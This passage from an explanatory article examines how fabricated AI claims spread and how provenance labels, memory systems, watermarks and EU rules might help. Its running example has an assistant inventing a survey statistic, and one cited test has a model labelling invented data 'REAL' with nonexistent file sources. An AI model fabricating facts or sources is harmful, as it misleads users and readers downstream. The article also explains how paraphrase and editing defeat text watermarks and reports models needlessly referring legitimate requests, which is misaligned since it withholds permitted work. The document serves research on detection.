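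Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. In another test with rewritten passages, the phrase "arrests for arson" was enough to produce the false claim in 58.3 percent of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. A later model might likewise claim that most small firms have no backup policy, but with a different percentage or none, so searching its answers for "62 percent" would miss the error.

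Training a model on true statements can correct its direct answers without fixing its performance on tasks that depend on them. In one version of the capitals experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones. After corrective training, the model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4 percent of comparisons but won only 10.8 percent of the card games, slightly fewer than random guessing would win. A model with the same corrective training but no false training won 88.4 percent. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected model won 82.7 percent. This milder result is probably a better guide for well-known facts, because the web usually contains both true and false statements about them, but an invented survey has no true counterpart. The correction experiments used only one model, with three runs of each version.

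Training also makes a false claim harder to trace. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compared models that received a false fact in the prompt with models that had learned it from 10,000 documents. When the original model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. The models trained on documents presented the fact as their own knowledge and held on to it more often when a user objected. On Thursday, the owner's assistant can at least point to the notes as its source for the survey, which a model that had learned about the survey in training could not do.

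### Vegetative electron microscopy

The nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy", which appears in published papers, is one of the few documented cases of a specific error passing from documents into models. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025), Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri trace it to two papers from the 1950s. The papers were printed in columns, and the software that digitized them joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next. The term later appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a separate translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

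Snoswell and colleagues asked several models to complete excerpts from the original papers. The early models GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce the term, but GPT-3 consistently did, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. Based on what is known about the models' training data, the researchers think the most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

In this test, a model that had memorized the faulty scan would complete an excerpt from it with the nonsense term, even if it never used the term elsewhere. The results are therefore good evidence that the error entered the models, but weaker evidence that the models put it into new papers. The term became more common in the 2020s, when researchers began to write with AI, but copying and mistranslation could also explain some of the increase. Because the term began as a scanning error, it also isn't an example of one model's own invention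 passing to another model. Such a case would be difficult to prove because many developers don't disclose their training data in detail.

People were slow to remove the error as well. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase on a public forum in November 2022. More than two years later, the publisher Elsevier told Retraction Watch (2025) that it was "content" with the wording in a paper whose senior author was one of its editors. Elsevier later issued a correction.

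Developers could remove every page that contains the phrase from their training data, but Snoswell and colleagues note that this would also remove the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense. The owner's figure would be even harder to filter, because "62 percent" appears on many pages where it is correct.

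## Marking where text came from

By the time a user pastes fabricated text into a later session, the information that a model wrote it has usually been lost. A provenance label, which records where text came from, could preserve that information. Software can put this label in four places.

| Place | Who writes the label | What it indicates | After copying as plain text | Whether a model uses it |
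|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message structure (the role) | The application | Who supposedly sent the message, such as the user or the assistant | Lost | Yes, mainly to decide whose instructions take priority |
| Memory record | The memory software | A date, a speaker or the original passage, depending on the system | Lost | Only if the software puts the label in the context |
| Document metadata | The program that creates or edits the file | Which person or software produced the file, and when | Lost | Only if other software reads it and passes it on |
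| The words themselves (a watermark) | The software that picks the model's words | That one company's model probably processed the passage | Often survives in long passages | Not directly, because reading it takes a secret key |

All four concern origin, so a true statement and an invented one from the same reply would get the same label.

### The backup policy from Monday to Thursday

Suppose the owner's assistant is a current Claude model, which watermarks its text.

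| Label | Monday's reply | Tuesday's notes file | Thursday's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Assistant | None | User |
| Memory record | Perhaps an entry saved from the chat | None | The entry, if the assistant retrieves it |
| Metadata | None | The owner as author, with Tuesday's date | None, because the owner pastes only the text |
| Watermark | Present, but faint in a short passage | None, because the owner typed the line | None in the notes, a new one in the draft |

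On Thursday, nothing connects the figure to a model unless a memory entry does. The role and the file's metadata both point to the owner. The only label that came with the figure is "survey", which is false.

The draft the model writes on Thursday gets its own watermark. The watermark covers both the invented figure and the owner's checked facts, so readers can't use it to tell them apart.

### Separating evidence from claims in memory

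A memory system has more room for labels than a pasted line does. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, apply the psychological theory of source monitoring to software. Their system, MEMIR, stores three types of material separately. Evidence consists of exact passages from the conversation. Cues are names, dates and topics that help the software search. Claims are statements that a model writes from the evidence, and only they can serve as facts in an answer. Every cue or claim x must meet this condition:

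sup(x) ≠ ∅ and sup(x) ⊆ S

S is the set of stored passages, and sup(x) is the set of passages that support x. Each item needs at least one supporting passage from the conversation.

When a question arrives, MEMIR works as follows.

1. It searches all three types of material.
2. It follows each passage or cue it finds to the claims linked to it, and discards anything without a linked claim.
3. A model selects the most useful claims.
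4. The answering model receives these claims with their evidence and dates, and has instructions to report insufficient evidence if they don't settle the question.

In one example, a search finds both an old plan for 3 PM and a later change to 4 PM. The attached passages show which came later, so the model can answer correctly.

On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about 20 long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.26 points, compared with 40.68 for the best of five existing systems. On questions that the conversation doesn't answer, where a system should abstain, MEMIR scored 37.5 and the next best system scored 25.0. If the test's ten categories are equally large, MEMIR correctly abstained on about 15 of 40 questions, compared with 10 for the next best system. That is an improvement, but MEMIR still answered most of the questions it should have declined. With the smaller Qwen3-14B as its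 model, it scored only 15.0 on abstention.

MEMIR also trails on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. On these questions in another test, LoCoMo, it scored 70.2, while the best system using the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 74.8. Jin and colleagues note that MEMIR organizes evidence but leaves reasoning across claims to the answering model.

The support rule has the same gap for fabrications as MemGuard's definitions. If the store includes the assistant's replies, Monday's sentence counts as a supporting passage for the claim about the survey.

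The Eywa system, which Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes, records the speaker's role and the time along with each original passage. Software saves this evidence before a model extracts any facts from it, and never rewrites it. Each extracted fact, which Joshi calls a belief, then has to pass four checks:

valid = support AND exact values AND subject AND polarity

A proposed fact must share wording with its source, match exact values such as percentages, and have a subject that appears in the passage or among known names. The check on exact values should catch a model changing 62 percent to 26 percent. A polarity check tests whether the fact keeps the source's negation and uncertainty. In one audit, the checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts.

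Joshi writes, "Provenance establishes source support, not external truth." If a user says something false, Eywa can record who said it and when, but it doesn't check whether it is true. Eywa can also miss the assistant's part in a claim. In the backup example, if the owner pastes the notes into a new session, Eywa would accurately record the line as a user's statement, with the correct time. The record would omit the assistant's part because the figure left the system on Monday and came back as the owner's words.

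By default, Eywa gives the answering model compact facts and keeps the original passages for audits, so the role label mainly helps someone who investigates an answer afterwards. But Eywa is weaker at retrieving what the assistant said, which anyone tracing a fabrication would need. In a test of whether it retrieved enough information, it succeeded on all 70 questions about what a user had said in one session, but on only 73.2 percent of the 56 about what the assistant had said.

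Ordinary software should write these labels, because a model can invent a source as easily as a fact. Arjun (2026), in *When AI memory, simulation and provenance collide*, describes testing an application that shows answers from several models side by side. One response labeled invented security data "REAL" and attributed it to named files. When Arjun asked for the files' full contents, the reply was that they didn't exist. Arjun concludes that the application itself should attach the document's identifier and retrieval time. This is one user's test of one product, but the advice is sound because a record of an actual search doesn't depend on a model's account of it.

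### Signed metadata in files

Ordinary metadata is easy to change, but the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, makes changes detectable. A program records how it created or edited a file, adds a digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs the record with a private key. A checker can then verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with the file. If someone has altered the file without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

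A signed record covers a text document as a whole. It could show which program produced a report and whether anyone had changed the report since, but not which sentences came from a model, unless the program had recorded that too. A sentence copied out of the report does not carry the record with it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude attaches such records to supported file types, and anyone can check them with a free tool. Converting or resaving a file can remove them.

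### How a text watermark works

Plain text has no space for metadata, as Free Press Journal explains in its account of Claude's watermark, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. The best-documented system in wide use is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Google has used it on Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.

A simplified version with a single round works like this.

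1. The model calculates probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens (four in the published design) and uses the result to give every possible token a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look like coin flips.
3. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks one at random.

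This changes a token's probability as follows:

new probability = p × (1 + g − G)

Here p is the token's original probability, g is its score, and G is the combined probability of all tokens with a score of 1. Suppose that after "Many small firms" the model gives "lack" 50 percent, "have" 30 percent and "skip" 20 percent, and that only "have" scores 1. G is then 0.3, so the probability of "have" rises to 51 percent, while "lack" falls to 35 percent and "skip" to 14 percent. With different preceding words, another token's probability might rise instead. Averaged over all possible scores, every token keeps its original probability, so readers don't notice a preference for particular words.

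The full system runs a tournament of many such rounds with new scores in each. To detect the mark, software with the key recalculates the scores from the text and checks whether the tokens score higher than chance would predict. In the one-round version, unmarked text should average 50 percent ones, and marked text should average:

expected share of ones = 0.75 − 0.25 × Σp²

The sum is taken over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If one token is certain, the sum is 1 and the share is 50 percent, so the mark disappears. If many tokens are equally likely, the share approaches 75 percent.

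Factual text therefore tends to carry a weaker mark. For example, "The capital of France is" has only one correct completion. Android Authority reports that Anthropic confirmed its watermark is reduced in factual passages. An invented number might be an exception, because the model may have had several almost equally likely numbers to choose from, but a single number is much too short for detection.

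Anthropic also uses a secret key to choose between equally natural words, but it hasn't published its detection method. The key works only for Claude's text, so a detector can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved, but it can't show that a person or another company's model wrote the text.

### Short, edited and translated passages

The one-round version also shows why length matters. In unmarked text of n tokens, the share of ones varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so it varies less in longer text. The table uses an assumed average of 60 percent ones for marked text.

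| Length | Standard deviation for unmarked text | Distance between 60% and 50%, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens | 14.4 points | 0.7 |
| 200 tokens | 3.5 points | 2.8 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.6 points | 6.3 |

The owner's note would be too short to classify even if the owner had copied it exactly. Real systems use more rounds and so get more evidence from each token, but they still need a minimum length of text. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters of the European code on marking AI content discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

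Editing weakens the mark out of proportion to the amount of text changed. In the published version of SynthID-Text, a token's scores depend on the token itself and the four before it, so they stay the same only if all five are unchanged. Replacing 10 percent of the tokens at random leaves about 59 percent (0.9⁵) with their original scores, and replacing 20 percent leaves about 33 percent. Translation replaces nearly all the tokens.

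The public evidence on Claude's watermark is much less precise. Anthropic gives no detection rates, but warns that the watermark may be undetectable in very short passages and in text that someone has heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed with other writing. Jonas Geiping, who studies watermarking at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing can remove a watermark, though lightly revising a long document usually won't.

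The owner couldn't check for the mark anyway, because Anthropic currently offers its detector only to certain organizations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies that need it to comply with the law. A model reading the notes on Thursday doesn't have the key either. The watermark could influence its answer only if the application ran a detector and added the result to the context.

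### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required such marks since August 2, 2026. It gives different duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them.

Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format so that software can detect that they are artificial. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply. A provider that violates the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It doesn't require watermarks on free-form text under 200 tokens, according to Search Engine Journal.

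Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A provider's invisible watermark doesn't replace this disclosure. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the European Commission has said so explicitly for deepfakes.

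These rules would do little about the 62 percent figure. A private business proposal probably isn't a publication on a matter of public interest, and the note is far below the length threshold. If the owner published the figure in an article, an editor could review the text and take responsibility for it without looking for the survey. According to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, the rules also exempt content from before August 2, so several years of fabrications will stay on the web without a label.

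### Whether models respond to labels

Even an accurate label helps only if the reader acts on it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested small models on four-option multiple-choice questions. They added a suggested answer, chosen regardless of whether it was right, and attributed it to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. They measured how much this changed the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the model would choose the suggested answer.

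In some prompts, they stated how often the source was right. By Bayes' rule, the suggestion should then change the log-odds by:

ideal change = log(3r ÷ (1 − r))

Here r is the source's stated accuracy, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A source that is right 25 percent of the time is only guessing, so the ideal change is zero. If it is right less often, the model should move away from its suggestion. But the two models tested, from the Qwen and Gemma families, moved toward the suggestion even when the source's stated accuracy was zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have increased the change by 5.89, but it increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

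Describing the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model had a larger effect, but the average change was still about +0.44, compared with at least 2 for the dog. If a model would otherwise choose an answer 25 percent of the time, a change of 0.44 raises that probability to 34 percent, and a change of 2 raises it to 71 percent. When the suggestion appeared in a mock retrieved document, an explicit warning not to trust it also reduced its influence but did not eliminate it.

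These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may weigh labels better. Kumar and Chopra's "verified source" note had a large effect on most models, so models do respond to labels, but not in proportion to what a label implies about accuracy.

Kwon measured both the benefit and the drawback of marking a record as unverified. In the table, the agent again decides about Alice's access to files. The first two columns show wrong approvals when its record of her rights was false, and the last shows how often it needlessly referred a request to someone else when the record was correct.

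| Model | Wrong approvals, no label | Wrong approvals, "unverified" label | Needless referrals, "unverified" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The models that heeded the label most also lost the most useful information. A stronger label, which told the agent not to trust the record and to refer any decision that depended on it, stopped all the wrong approvals. But all five models then referred every request when the record was correct, too. They had no other information with which to tell a true record from a false one, and a label can't supply it. (Bronder's "unchecked" record had a similar problem.)

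Where the doubt appears also matters. When the claim itself described Alice's admin status as recorded but never verified, wrong approvals fell to 1 percent or less in every model. Kwon concludes that models can ignore a tag next to a confident statement more easily than uncertainty in the statement itself.

Labels on individual documents can help more when the context contains better alternatives. *CrEst* (2025) cites earlier research in which manual credibility ratings significantly improved models' answers. Because such ratings take work, *CrEst* proposes estimating credibility from how well the documents agree. That could make a fabrication look credible in the company's shared folder, where three documents repeat it.

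Labeling text as AI-generated affects models' judgments very differently depending on the task. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models comparing literary style preferred the AI-generated piece 54.5 percent of the time without labels, 39.9 percent when it was correctly labeled and 65.7 percent when it was labeled as human. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models rated how much they agreed with statements, and attributing a statement to a language model changed agreement by less than one percentage point in the models with the clearest effects. Agreement with a claim is closer than literary preference to what matters for fabrications, so an "AI-generated" label on the owner's notes might have changed very little.

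### Whether people respond to labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it was traditional. The researchers told participants that the comments came from a person, an AI or one of two combinations of both, or gave them no label. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

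| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments (1–5) |
|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The labels "human" and "human with AI assistance" had a large effect, leading people to accept bad arguments. People also spent about three minutes less on the task under these labels. They were no more critical of text labeled as AI than of unlabeled text, and they rated sound comments similarly under every label. The labels affected the three commercial models in the study much less than they affected people.

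For an invented statistic, a misleading human label may therefore be a bigger problem than a missing AI label. A colleague who opens the shared proposal sees the owner's name on it, which works much like the human label in the experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because people can find a fallacy by reading carefully but can't tell from the wording that a survey doesn't exist.

Other studies have found that AI labels do reduce trust. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people considered text less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label's other effects were limited. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) cites research in which people were less willing to follow health advice if they thought an AI had written it.

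Any such caution may not last until a later session. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 1951 finding by Hovland and Weiss that people discount information from an untrustworthy source when they receive it, but less so as time passes. They may remember the claim but no longer connect it with its source, as people often did with their chatbot's ideas in the study by Zindulka and colleagues.

### The costs of labeling

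Marking too much text can be as misleading as marking too little. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person can carry Claude's watermark if Claude tidied or translated it. An article that quotes Claude can also carry the watermark, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). In both cases the watermark is working as designed, because it indicates that Claude processed some of the words, but it doesn't prove that Claude came up with the content.

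The owner's case is the reverse. Claude came up with the figure, but the typed note has no watermark. If the company checked only marked text, it might spend time on a carefully researched press release and overlook the note.

Labels can also lead people to discard true statements. Suppose 95 of every 100 statistics with an AI label are accurate. A reader who ignores them all loses 95 facts to avoid five errors. Treating the label as a reason to look for a source would be better, but the reader would have to check all 100 statistics to find the five bad ones. If checking takes that much effort, people may soon start ignoring the label.

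More detailed labels raise privacy concerns. Claude's watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organization or a chat. This protects users, but the owner could never use the mark to trace text back to Monday's session. A memory system that allows such tracing has to keep the original conversation, which may include sensitive details and things that other people said. Eywa therefore lets users delete its evidence, although the software is not allowed to rewrite it.

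Deleting a record has to remove every copy of it. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that records speech for people with memory problems and links each saved memory to the part of the conversation it came from. An early version kept its data in three databases, and if a deletion failed in one of them, the memory could still turn up in a search, so the researchers moved everything into a single database. In their survey and pilot study, privacy was a greater obstacle to adoption than accuracy.

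The simplest label needs none of this technology. On Tuesday the owner could have typed "Claude says 62% of small firms have no backup policy; haven't found the survey". That note would survive copying, and both a colleague and a model could read it. It puts the doubt in the claim itself, where Kwon found models were most likely to take it into account. Someone could still drop the second half when shortening the note, and memory software often removes this kind of hedge.
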